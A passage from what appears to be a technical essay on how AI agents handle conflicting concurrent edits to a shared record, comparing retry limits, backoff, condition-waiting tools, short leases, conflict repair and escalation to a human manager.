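With q at 50%, an agent allowed three attempts succeeds 87.5% of the time, and one allowed eight succeeds 99.6% of the time. With q at 90%, the figures fall to 27% and 57%. If an attacker adds a note before every attempt, q is 100% and the agent fails whatever the limit. Lowering the limit from eight attempts to three makes this attack easier, because the attacker needs only three notes instead of eight.

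Pausing between attempts has a similar weakness. Brooker (2022) argues in *What is Backoff For?* that it helps in the short term but has lasting value only if it reduces the total amount of work. An agent that waits ten minutes may outlast a nightly import, but a colleague running a script will still be making changes when the agent resumes.

For status checks, the host can offer a tool that waits until a condition is met. The agents in *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark of long monitoring tasks, have a tool that takes a condition and a maximum waiting time. It watches a web page, limits how often it calls a model to assess changes, and makes a final check when the time is up. One call to such a tool could replace the 36 status checks in Yu and colleagues' example. But the tool's model calls still cost money, so the host has to count them too.

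With a short lease, the server reserves the record for the agent for, say, 30 seconds when the agent rereads it. Other writers wait until the agent has promoted the snapshot or the lease has run out. This stops the audit notes from interfering, and it takes two extra calls. A validation failure that arrives during the lease, however, also has to wait until after the promotion. The server could delay only the changes that don't affect the required facts, but it would then need the same list of facts as a predicate guard. It also has to limit who may take a lease and how often, or the colleague could take one lease after another and keep the agent out.

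Another approach is to repair the agent's work after a conflict instead of discarding it. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a system that does this when agents change the same data, and reports that it used about as many tokens as running the agents one after another. Repair could reduce the tokens each conflict uses, but a record that keeps changing could still require repeated repairs.

Once the agent reaches its retry limit, it makes sense to hand the task to a person. The host should show which fields changed between attempts and who changed them. A manager who sees three audit notes from the same account can ask the colleague to stop or suspend the script, which the agent usually can't do. The manager's approval should cover the facts that matter, such as the import and its validation status, and not just the version number. Otherwise, the next audit note would invalidate the approval too.
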